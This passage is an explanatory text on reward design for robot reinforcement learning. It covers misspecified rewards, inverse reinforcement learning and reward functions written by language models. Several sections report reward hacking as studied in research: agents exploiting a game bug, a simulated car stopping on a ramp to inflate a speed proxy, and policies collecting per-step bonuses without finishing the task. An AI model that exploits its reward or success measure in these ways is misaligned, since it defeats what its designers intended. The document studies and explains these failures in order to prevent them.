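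In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained a controller to give insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, using a reward that covered health risk but not monetary cost. Larger neural networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, yet the larger network's treatment still cost more overall. That is a failure for a patient who wants the lowest expected cost, as Pan and colleagues assumed, but many patients would gladly pay for the lower risk.

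### When ending or prolonging an episode pays

A reward also has to fit the rule that ends an episode. Suppose a fall ends the episode, and a walking robot early in training gets a net reward of −0.5 per step because its penalties outweigh its positive rewards. With γ = 0.99, staying up forever gives a return of −0.5/(1 − 0.99) = −50, while falling immediately gives a return close to zero, so the robot learns to fall.

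One solution is to penalise a fall directly. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) lists a weight of −200 for termination on the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. In the example above, a penalty of 200 would make falling worthwhile only if the robot lost more than 2 per step by staying up. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) instead reward the robot for every step without a fall. They also start with small penalties and raise them as episodes get longer.

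Rewarding survival can create the opposite problem. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in the video game Riverraid for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents earned a high reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation continued.

The drawer task can fail in this way without any bug. Suppose the arm gets a reward of 0.5 for each step it grips the middle handle, and a reward of 10 for opening the drawer, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, holding the handle forever has a discounted return of 50, so the best policy is to hold the handle and never open the drawer.

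### Treating a means as an end

Gripping the handle matters only because it leads to an open drawer. The state of having gripped it therefore has high value but should have no reward of its own. By rewarding the grip, the designer has treated value as reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even slight confusion between the two can produce the worst possible behaviour.

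Their example has three states, and in two of them the agent can choose to stay or move:

- In the common state, the agent earns 0. If it tries to move, it reaches the instrumental state with a small probability ε.
- In the instrumental state, it earns −1. A move always takes it to the terminal goal.
- At the terminal goal, it earns a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

The agent is meant to maximize average reward per step. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 over those 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays in the instrumental state earns −1 per step, the lowest average possible under any policy.

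The instrumental state still has a high value. Starting there instead of in the common state is worth about 97, because the agent earns 99 over the next two steps, compared with its usual average of 0.97 per step.

Now suppose the proxy reward is a mixture of 95% true reward and 5% value. The instrumental state gives a reward of 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97 = 3.9, and the terminal goal still gives about 100. Completing the cycle earns about 104 over 102 steps, or 1.02 per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 3.9 per step. The best policy under the proxy is therefore the worst one under the true reward. With these numbers, this happens whenever value makes up more than about 2% of the mixture. Marklund and colleagues prove that it happens for any fixed share, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

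The result requires that the agent cannot collect the large reward often and can easily remain in a state that is promising but gives little reward. Many robot tasks seem to meet both conditions. For example, a robot that has opened a drawer cannot open it again until someone closes it, but its arm can hold the handle indefinitely. However, the theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work.

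Value does no such harm when it serves as a potential, because the shaping reward then depends on changes in value.

### Do more capable learners exploit flaws more?

Pan and colleagues tested this in four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and Riverraid. They wrote a true reward for each environment and nine flawed proxies in total. Some proxies gave the right quantities the wrong weights, some used a different measure of the same concept, and one monitored only part of the road. They trained agents on each proxy, scored them on the true reward, and varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

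The true reward fell with larger networks for five of the nine proxies, and suddenly for four of those five. In one traffic task, the true reward was higher for shorter commutes, but the proxy measured average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a self-driving car onto a highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

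Other kinds of capability had similar effects. In Riverraid, when the proxy penalised jerky movement too lightly, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. But more capability did not always hurt. When the proxy rewarded survival without shooting, larger networks generally flew better and also scored more points.

In most of the environments, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even when hacking occurred. An engineer therefore cannot show that a proxy is safe by checking that it agrees with the intended objective on ordinary behaviour. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

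These results show that the problem can occur, but five out of nine doesn't estimate how often it does, because Pan and colleagues chose the proxies to be flawed. None of the environments involved a robot arm or a walking robot. Marklund and colleagues' later theorem helps explain why a small flaw can have such a large effect when a learner optimises well.

Other later work suggests that capability is only part of the explanation. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested 5,196 reward functions in a small grid world. One of them led to a total true score over training of about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 with 0.99. The rankings of the reward functions under the two discount factors were almost uncorrelated (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). A reward that works with one learning setup may therefore fail with another.

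### How experts write rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. At least 13 used shaping, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane. Of the ten papers they examined in detail, eight used shaping, and none of those eight explicitly separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether it preserved the best policy.

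They then compared the returns for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information for this comparison, and in seven of those nine, the reward function gave the crash a higher return.

Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. For example, if a successful drive returns 10, a crash returns −90 and staying parked returns 0, the break-even point is one crash in ten drives. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions had a break-even crash rate about 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

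One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. Small crash penalties are also practical early in training, when an agent that crashes constantly may otherwise learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

All eight research teams that described their reward design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

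Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design a reward within an hour. The agent lived in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and thirst returned with probability 0.1 on each step. The goal was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

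For 53% of participants, the best policy under their final reward failed the intended task in at least one layout of the grid. Shaping was used by 97% of participants, although every available algorithm could learn from a simple reward of 1 whenever the agent was not hungry.

One participant chose a reward of −1 per step when the agent is hungry and thirsty, 0.3 when it is only hungry, −0.35 when it is only thirsty and 1 when it is neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that reaches it earns 1 per step instead of the 0.3 it would earn at the water, but thirst returns after about ten steps on average, so it gains about 7. It then walks back hungry and thirsty, earning −1 per step instead of 0.3, and loses 11.7 over the nine steps.

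This participant had ranked the states by how good they seemed, and 83% of the group described doing something similar. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

Participants also abandoned rewards that worked well. Twenty-two participants tried more than one reward and settled on one that was valid in at least the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had tried another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is somewhat harsh, because participants only had to make their reward work with an algorithm of their own choice. Spending an hour on an unfamiliar grid world is also very different from spending months on one robot.

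### Why careful tuning can still work

Hand-written rewards have nevertheless produced capable walking robots. Seo and colleagues note that rewards for humanoids often have more than 20 terms, but their own has fewer than ten. The robot earns reward for following the commanded speed and turning rate, lifting its feet to the right height and not falling. It is penalized for jerky actions, a leaning torso, extreme joint positions and crossed feet.

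With these terms, the Unitree G1 and Booster T1 humanoids learned to walk over rough ground and withstand pushes in 15 minutes of training in simulation on one graphics processor. Seo and colleagues then ran policies on the real robots. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses one set of reward definitions for humanoids weighing from 18 to 66 kilograms and includes tests on several of the physical robots.

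Walking suits this approach. A simulator knows the robot's exact speed, which is most of what the user wants, and the task has no end goal that the robot could delay reaching. Fewer terms and shorter training runs also let engineers test many versions. An engineer who sees a robot shuffle can add a term for lifting its feet and retrain it within the hour. But if each pull slightly loosens the drawer's handle and the simulator does not model the screws, an engineer watching the simulation will not see that the reward is missing a term.

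## Can a language model write the reward?

Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to write reward functions by trial and error. In simulation, these rewards often match or beat those written by experts. But choosing between drafts still requires a measure of success, which a person usually has to write.

### How the loop works

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, describe a loop that much later work builds on or compares itself with. For the drawer task, it would run as follows:

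1. The language model receives a sentence describing the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists the available variables, such as the gripper's position and how far each drawer is open.
2. It writes several reward functions as Python code. Each returns the total reward and also the value of every term in it.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each draft. A separate success measure, the fitness function, then scores each policy.
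4. The program sends the best-scoring draft back to the model, together with the value of each term and the success score at intervals during training. The model writes a new batch, and the loop repeats.

The term-by-term statistics help locate a fault. Suppose one term rewards closeness to the handle and another rewards how far the drawer is open. If the first rises during training while the second stays at zero, the arm is reaching the handle but not pulling. The success score would be zero both for this arm and for one that never moved. When Ma and colleagues removed these statistics and sent back only the success score, performance on nine standard simulator tasks fell by 28.6% on average.

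For each task, the system ran five searches. Each search had five rounds, and the system wrote 16 draft reward functions per round, for a total of 400 drafts. Some drafts did not run, but the first round of every search produced at least one that did. A single search took less than a day on eight GPUs.

### What the first systems achieved

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Rewards written by GPT-4 beat the experts' rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The experts had an advantage because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for their rewards, but Eureka also had one, because its rewards had been selected with the same fitness function used to grade the final policies.

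Many of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards. On every task tested, starting the search from an expert's reward produced a better reward than either the expert's or the one Eureka had found alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lets a person watch videos of the trained policy and comment between drafts of the reward. Even without comments, the generated rewards did about as well as or better than expert ones on 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks. On one drawer-opening task, the policy trained with the generated reward succeeded more often than the one trained with the expert's.

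*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) gave the model less freedom. People wrote the reward terms in advance, and the model only chose which to use and set their targets and weights. A planner then searched for the highest-reward actions at each control step, so no training was needed. Users could watch the robot and correct it immediately, and one user got a simulated four-legged robot to moonwalk with four instructions. The system solved 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the model called ready-made skills.

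In that system, the model first described the desired motion in words and then turned the description into reward settings. Without the first step, it often failed on the drawer task because it rewarded opening the drawer but left out a reward for bringing the hand to the handle.

Text2Reward and Language to Rewards were both used on real robot arms. Reward code needs variables that are often unavailable outside a simulator, as Zhang and colleagues note, but both teams computed the reward in simulation. For Text2Reward, Xie and colleagues trained a policy in simulation and then ran it on a Franka arm, which picked up and stacked cubes. The policy needed the cubes' positions, so a program estimated them from a depth camera. For Language to Rewards, Yu and colleagues rebuilt the scene in a simulator and planned there, and their arm pushed and grasped objects. They added a reward term for steady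 motion because the planner kept finding movements that the hardware could not perform.

As with hand-written rewards, transfer of this kind depends on the simulator modelling whatever matters, such as the screws in the drawer's handle.

### Letting demonstrations set the weights

A language model may know that smoothness and drawer position both matter without knowing how many points each is worth. Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2024), in *ELEMENTAL*, which they presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, therefore split the job. A vision-language model reads the simulator code, a description of the task and images from a demonstration. For the cabinet task, robotics experts chose four frames, from the starting position to the open drawer. The model then writes a list of features φ, each measuring something about the state, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

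R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …

The weights θ come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour assumed to score well under that reward. After each round of training, the program compares each feature's total in the demonstration with its total in the robot's attempts. The weight on drawer opening rises if the drawer is open for longer in the demonstration, and the weight on jerkiness falls if the robot's motion is jerkier than the demonstrator's. The program also sends both sets of totals back to the language model, which revises the features.

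In simulated tests, ELEMENTAL improved task success over earlier methods by 42.3%, and by 41.3% on altered versions of the tasks. The demonstration replaces a success score in the feedback, but this feedback covers only the features the model has written. If none of them measures strain on the handle, a rough pull and a gentle one can have the same totals.

### How drafts fail

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, examined what goes wrong in sparse tasks with clear stages. Most of their tests used small grid worlds, where an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In reward code by Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, they found two common faults and a rarer one:

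- **Reward flooding.** Small rewards on every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One draft paid 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time.
- **Misreading the interface.** The code confuses one action with another, or relies on variables that the documentation does not list.
- **Weak shaping.** The bonuses are too small to guide exploration. This is hard to distinguish from a failure of the learning algorithm.

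Success depended far more on the reward draft than on chance variation in training. On the DoorKey-8×8 task, the standard deviation of the success rate was 47.5 percentage points across reward drafts and 0.3 points across repeated training runs with the same draft.

Their remedy is to train each draft for 500 episodes and check the results against simple rules. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the program warns the model that the agent may be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. If reward and success are both below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The model can revise its code in up to three rounds of this before full training. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

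| Task | No shaping | One draft | With refinement | Hand-written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

These figures make the diagnosis look more useful than it is, because only the refinement prompt listed common faults to avoid. On KeyCorridor, refinement with scores alone reached 11.5%, and adding the list without any specific warnings raised this to 70.7%.

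Wang and colleagues then added the same list and a full description of the interface to the prompt for the single draft, and compared three models on two tasks. Refinement now changed average success by between −5.6 and +15.7 points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek V4 Pro's first draft already reached 99.5% success on DoorKey-8×8, and none of the three models misread the interface. A good description of the task and its pitfalls therefore seems to account for much of the gain.

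### Why such bonuses carry no guarantee

Generated rewards often include a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone or a small bonus at every step. Wang and colleagues point out that these bonuses are not necessarily potential-based, so they may change which policy is best.

Per-step bonuses can give a robot more total reward for never finishing a task than for completing it. For example, one robot arm received more reward for holding a drawer's handle than for opening the drawer.

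A one-time bonus avoids this but can still change which route is best. Suppose the middle drawer is already ajar, so the arm can pull it open by its edge in 50 steps, while using the handle takes 60. With a reward of 1 for the open drawer, the discounted returns are 0.61 for the edge and 0.55 for the handle. If the arm also gets a bonus of 0.2 for touching the handle, which it does on step 40 of the longer route, that route's return rises to 0.69 and the arm takes it. A potential-based bonus would leave the shorter route ahead, because the arm would lose the bonus again by the end of the episode. A designer who wants a guarantee that the bonus won't change the best route could ask the model to write a potential function instead.

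### When during training to trust a draft

A reward that suits a skilled policy may be useless to one early in training. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this on the simulated cabinet task with three candidate rewards. At several points in training, they copied the learner, trained each copy briefly on a different reward, and scored all the copies with the same success measure.

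At the first checkpoint, 500, repeated tests often ranked different rewards first. An arm that rarely reaches the handle gives little evidence about rewards that differ in how they score pulling. The first reliable rankings appeared at checkpoint 1,000 with longer tests and 1,500 with shorter ones. More skill did not always help, though, since no ranking at checkpoint 2,000 met the study's standard.

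Wu and colleagues also tried starting with a dense reward and then switching to one closer to the task. With hand-structured rewards, this raised the average peak success score from 0.215 to 0.389 and the final score from 0.022 to 0.163. But results varied so much across the eight runs that the difference in peak scores could easily be chance (p = 0.305). Giving the baseline extra training to match what the comparisons used raised its peak to 0.339, though its final score stayed near zero.

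The same schedule raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639 for one set of candidate rewards written by language models, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 for another. Repeatedly switching to whichever reward looked best did worse than never switching. Engineers should therefore be wary of discarding a draft reward because of a short early test, but there is no dependable rule yet for when to switch.

### The measure of success

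These comparisons are only as reliable as the success measure they use. In Eureka, the cabinet task counts as solved when the drawer's position exceeds 0.39. The measure does not include the handle, the other drawers or the force of the pull, so the search does not select for gentle policies over rough ones.

An outright mistake in the measure does more damage. Suppose the arm should open the middle drawer, but the measure counts any open drawer as a success. One draft of the reward teaches the arm to open the middle drawer in 80% of attempts, and another teaches it to open the top drawer, which is easier to reach, in 95%. The program keeps the second draft, even though the first is better. Writing more drafts makes this kind of error more likely, because there are more chances that one will score well on the faulty measure without doing the task.

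Wang and colleagues had a related problem with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The task had no definition of success, so the software recorded every attempt as a failure. High reward with no success triggered the warning about reward hacking in every round, and the model responded by removing useful terms from the reward. The robot's return was 525, versus 882 when trained on the standard reward for the same number of episodes. Removing the false warning did not raise the return, and Wang and colleagues think the robot mainly needed longer training.

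Human judgement can replace the fitness function. Ma and colleagues tried this with a simulated humanoid, whose fitness function measured only running speed. A person commented on its running in everyday language, and the language model revised the reward accordingly. Twenty students then compared videos of the resulting policy and the one trained with Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the policy based on the comments, although it ran a bit slower. This is direct evidence that the highest-scoring reward may not be the one people want, but it comes from one pair of policies.

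Xie and colleagues used comments to clarify what an instruction meant. When the model was told to make a four-legged robot lie down, it wrote a reward that left the robot upside down, and one comment fixed this. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to almost 100% when the model started from an example of expert code, but helped less when it did not. They wrote these comments themselves and could see the success curve as well as the videos, so human judgement only partly replaced the success measure here.

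Human attention also limits how many reward drafts a search can test. Eureka's automatic version tested 80 drafts in each search, while the version with human comments wrote one draft per round. Vision-language models that score video directly could review far more policies than a person, but errors in their scores would affect which reward the program keeps.

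## How is a reward learned from demonstrations?

Many people can easily show a robot how to open a drawer but could not write a reward function for the task. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such demonstrations by assuming that the demonstrator's behaviour scores well under it. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the inferred reward.

### Why not just copy the actions?

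The simpler alternative to learning a reward is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from what the robot observes. This needs no reward and no trial and error. But it needs a record of the actions, which a video lacks, and the policy only learns what to do in situations like the ones in the demonstrations. If the gripper drifts two centimetres from the handle, there may be no demonstration of how to get back, and the next action may take it further away.

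A reward can still apply in situations that no one demonstrated. If someone moves the cabinet or replaces the robot's arm with a longer one, the recorded joint movements no longer work, but an open middle drawer is still the right goal. The drawbacks are that the robot has to practise and that the inferred reward may be wrong.

### Rewards that make the expert look best

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which reward functions make a known policy optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state. The expert's action is then optimal if no other action leads to better states on average:

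Σ P(s′ | s, expert's action) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and action a

The sums are over possible next states, and V is the value of following the expert's policy under the candidate reward. When the arm is holding the handle, the expert pulls instead of letting go, so the condition requires V to be at least as high for an open drawer as for a shut one.

A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, since every policy is then optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added a preference among the solutions. Their objective favours rewards under which the expert's action beats the alternatives by a wide margin, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). It also caps the size of the rewards and penalises their total, so that most states get no reward. This gives a usable answer, but the preference is a guess, because a demonstration provides no evidence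 that the demonstrator's mistakes would have been as harmful as possible.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the need to find the true reward. They assumed, as ELEMENTAL later did, that it is a weighted sum of features, so a policy's return is the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals. A learner whose totals match the expert's therefore earns the same return, whatever the true weights are. The algorithm works as follows:

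1. Start with any policy and measure its average feature totals.
2. Find the weights, with a limit on their overall size, under which the expert beats every policy so far by the largest margin.
3. Train a new policy on the reward with those weights and add it to the list.
4. Stop if the margin in step 2 was already tiny. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Suppose one feature counts steps with the middle drawer open and another counts steps in contact with the top drawer. The expert's totals are 30 and 1. The first policy does nothing, so its totals are both 0, and a positive weight on opening is enough to give the expert a higher reward. The next policy opens the drawer sooner but scrapes along the top one, for totals of 32 and 12. The expert's reward is now higher only if the penalty for a step of contact is at least 0.18 times the reward for a step with the drawer open, so the new weights penalise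 contact.

Ge's lecture slides, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list walking by four-legged robots and simulated highway driving among the problems that this line of work helped solve. However, the features had to be known in advance.

### The maximum-entropy model

Many different policies can match the expert's feature totals, and real demonstrators are inconsistent. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by treating demonstrations as random draws in which better trajectories are more likely:

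P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Among all distributions with the right feature totals, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it favours no trajectory more than those totals require. (The formula is for a world without chance. Ziebart later developed a version for uncertain outcomes, called maximum causal entropy.)

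Suppose the arm can produce three trajectories, and the reward adds 2 points for opening the drawer and subtracts 1 for bumping the top drawer.

| Trajectory | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opens the drawer cleanly | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Opens it but bumps the top drawer | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Leaves it shut | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The program learns the weights by adjusting them until the observed demonstrations are as probable as possible. As in ELEMENTAL, the adjustment to each weight depends on a difference, here the feature's average in the demonstrations minus its average under the model. Suppose that of 20 demonstrations, 17 are clean, two include a bump and one fails. The drawer opens in 95% of the demonstrations and 91% of the model's trajectories, so the weight on opening rises. Bumps occur in 10% of the demonstrations but 24% of the model's trajectories,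 so the weight on bumps falls. The weights settle at about 2.83 for opening and −2.14 for a bump, where the model's probabilities for a clean opening, a bump and a failure match their shares of the demonstrations (0.85, 0.10 and 0.05).

A failed demonstration is improbable but possible under this model, whereas it would be impossible under a model of a perfect expert. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues fitted such a model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers and used it to predict drivers' next turns, routes and destinations.

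The difficulty is Z, because a real arm has far too many possible trajectories to sum over.

### A classifier that supplies the reward

Adversarial methods replace that sum with samples from the learner. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner gets reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The learner practises, then the discriminator trains on the new data, which changes the reward, and the cycle repeats.

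Suppose that in one state the expert pulls 80% of the time and lets go 20%, while the learner pulls 40% and lets go 60%. If both visit this state equally often, the ideal classifier assigns a probability of D = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67 that a pull came from the expert. For letting go, D = 0.25. The reward log D − log(1 − D) is therefore 0.69 for pulling and −1.10 for letting go, so the learner shifts towards pulling.

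Once the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 for both actions and both rewards are zero. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is why generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a well-known method from 2016, yields a policy but no reusable reward. Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), gives the classifier a fixed form:

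D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

The learner's action probability π is known, so the classifier only has to learn f. At the end of training, D is 0.5 only if exp(f) equals the expert's action probability. In the example, f ends at −0.22 for pulling and −1.61 for letting go, so it still favours pulling. Fu and colleagues show that, when the policy is optimal for the current f, training this classifier changes f in the same direction as fitting the maximum-entropy model.

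But f now only records how often the expert took each action. A robot trained on this reward learns to imitate the expert, and in a changed environment the reward may be no more useful than copying the expert's actions.

### What demonstrations cannot reveal

More generally, many rewards explain the same behaviour. A potential-based shaping term adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to every trajectory from one starting state, because the terms in between cancel. If Φ(s₀) is −3, the three rewards in the table become 5, 4 and 3. The exponentials and Z all grow by a factor of e³, so the probabilities are still 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. More demonstrations therefore can't show whether the demonstrator's reward included this term.

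Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what remains unknown after unlimited demonstrations. For an expert who follows the maximum causal entropy model, three things do:

- any potential-based shaping term
- the rewards of transitions that can never occur from the starting states
- how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes

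Demonstrations can fail to distinguish a reward from its reverse. Suppose a robot arm's pull opens a sticky drawer half the time, and the true reward is 1 if the drawer opens and 0 if it sticks. The reversed reward, 0 if it opens and 1 if it sticks, has the same average of 0.5. If doing something else earns 0.3, pulling is better under both rewards, so an expert would behave the same way under either.

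If the expert is perfectly optimal, even more of the reward remains unknown. For example, if the expert never goes near the bottom drawer, rewards there can take almost any value, as long as they don't make a detour to the drawer better than what the expert did.

Demonstrations can be enough to teach a robot a task even if they don't identify the task's reward. If the robot only has to behave optimally in the environment where the demonstrations took place, any reward that fits the data will lead to good behaviour from the usual starting states.

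The reversed reward can mislead the robot when the environment changes. Suppose someone oils the drawer, so that a pull now works 90% of the time. Pulling earns 0.9 under the true reward but 0.1 under the reversed one, so a robot with the reversed reward will choose the alternative worth 0.3. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the outcome probabilities of an action change, its average reward in the new environment can take any value. If the probabilities change for every action in every state, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly could make any policy optimal. This applies to robots that learn a reward in simulation and use it in the real world, where physics always differs slightly.

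The theorem covers the worst case and assumes that rewards can vary with the outcome of an action. It shows that demonstrations alone do not guarantee transfer, but it does not show that transfer will usually fail. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining demonstrations from several environments. For instance, if the demonstrator also pulls the oiled drawer, that demonstration rules out the reversed reward.

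Having few demonstrations makes it harder to tell which features matter. If the middle drawer is the only white one in every recording, the recordings don't show whether its colour or its position matters. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes a method for addressing this called Masked IRL, which uses a language model and a spoken or written instruction to identify the relevant parts of the state.

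### Separating the task from the shaping

Fu and colleagues tried to make rewards transferable by splitting f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The first part, g, is the reward the robot keeps. The other two terms have the form of potential-based shaping, and the program discards them after training. Moving towards the handle is a good action because it leads to a more valuable state. h can account for that increase in value, so g can reward only the open drawer.

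Crucially, g must depend on the state alone. A reward that also depended on the action could give a high value to pulling because pulling used to open the drawer, and it would still do so after someone fitted a latch that opens with a push. Fu and colleagues prove that a learned reward can stay correct under every possible change in the environment's dynamics only if it is a function of state alone.

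The split recovers the true reward, up to an added constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, actions have predictable outcomes, and the states are sufficiently connected. The constant is harmless if episodes never end, but otherwise it can change which policy is best, as with the walking robot that did better by falling.

In simulation, AIRL with a state-only reward transferred well. Fu and colleagues trained it in a maze where the way to the goal went round the left of a wall, then changed the maze so that the only way was round the right. Of the inverse methods and copied policies they tested, it alone reached the goal consistently. In a second test, they learned a reward from a four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Retrained on the learned reward, the robot turned round and crawled with its hind legs, scoring 130 on average. This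 was much better than the −59 scored by the policy copied with GAIL, but well below the 316 from training on the true reward.

A state-only reward also cannot penalize particular actions, such as jerky ones. With 50 demonstrations and no change in the environment, AIRL scored about the same as GAIL across four standard tasks. In one of them, which uses a running robot called Half-Cheetah, restricting AIRL to state-only rewards lowered its score from 1,840 to 892. An engineer who doesn't expect the environment to change may reasonably prefer the unrestricted version.

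### Learning from imperfect demonstrations

All these methods treat the demonstrator's behavior as the standard. The maximum-entropy model allows for occasional mistakes, but if a person using a joystick that is hard to control bumps the top drawer every time, the program will infer that bumps are acceptable. The demonstrations also give it no basis for rewarding a wider opening than they show.

Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, or T-REX, uses a different kind of evidence. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, ask only for demonstrations in order of quality, all of which may be poor. A neural network r(s) assigns a reward to each state, and training pushes the total for the better trajectory above the total for the worse one. For a pair in which B ranks above A, the loss is

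loss = −log [exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))]

where r(A) and r(B) are the totals. If they are 2 and 3, the loss is 0.31. If they are the other way round, it is 1.31. A reward of zero everywhere, which fits any set of unranked demonstrations, would get a loss of 0.69 on every pair, so the ranking rules it out.

Suppose three demonstrations open the drawer by 5, 10 and 15 centimetres and are ranked in that order, from worst to best. A reward that increases with the opening fits the ranking, and a robot trained on it may open the drawer the full 30 centimetres. But a reward that increases with anything else that also increased across the demonstrations, such as the duration of the attempt, fits the ranking equally well.

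Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents. To get enough training data, they cut the demonstrations into thousands of pairs of short clips. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. In Breakout, for example, it scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32.

T-REX scored 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong, its learned reward favoured long games in which neither side won clearly. In Q\*bert, T-REX scored 32,346 against a best demonstration of 800, even though its learned reward predicted scores poorly. The agent had found a repeatable trick that appeared in no demonstration and happened to score points, but a trick found this way could just as easily have hurt its score.

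In three simulated walking tasks, T-REX clearly outran its demonstrators with two robots but not consistently with the third. It can also learn from imperfect rankings. When crowd workers ranked the Atari demonstrations, their pairwise judgements were right only 63% to 88% of the time, yet T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Brown and colleagues also ranked demonstrations by how long the agent producing them had trained, and the results on the walking tasks were mostly comparable. This suggests a robot could learn a reward by watching a beginner improve.

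### Learning from examples of success alone

Showing the result is sometimes easier than demonstrating the whole task. For example, a person can photograph an open middle drawer from several angles without moving the robot's arm through the motion. A classifier then learns to tell these photographs from images of failures, and its output serves as the reward.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that a model that judges success can reject only the kinds of failure that its negative examples cover. If the gripper is beside the drawer handle in every success photograph and far from it in every failure photograph, a classifier trained on them may reward the gripper's position instead of the drawer being open, and the arm then learns to hover beside a closed drawer.

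One remedy is to keep adding images from the robot's latest attempts as negative examples. Fu, Levine and three co-authors did this in 2018 in a method called variational inverse control with events. When the arm starts hovering beside the shut drawer, images of it hovering become negative examples, and the reward for hovering falls.

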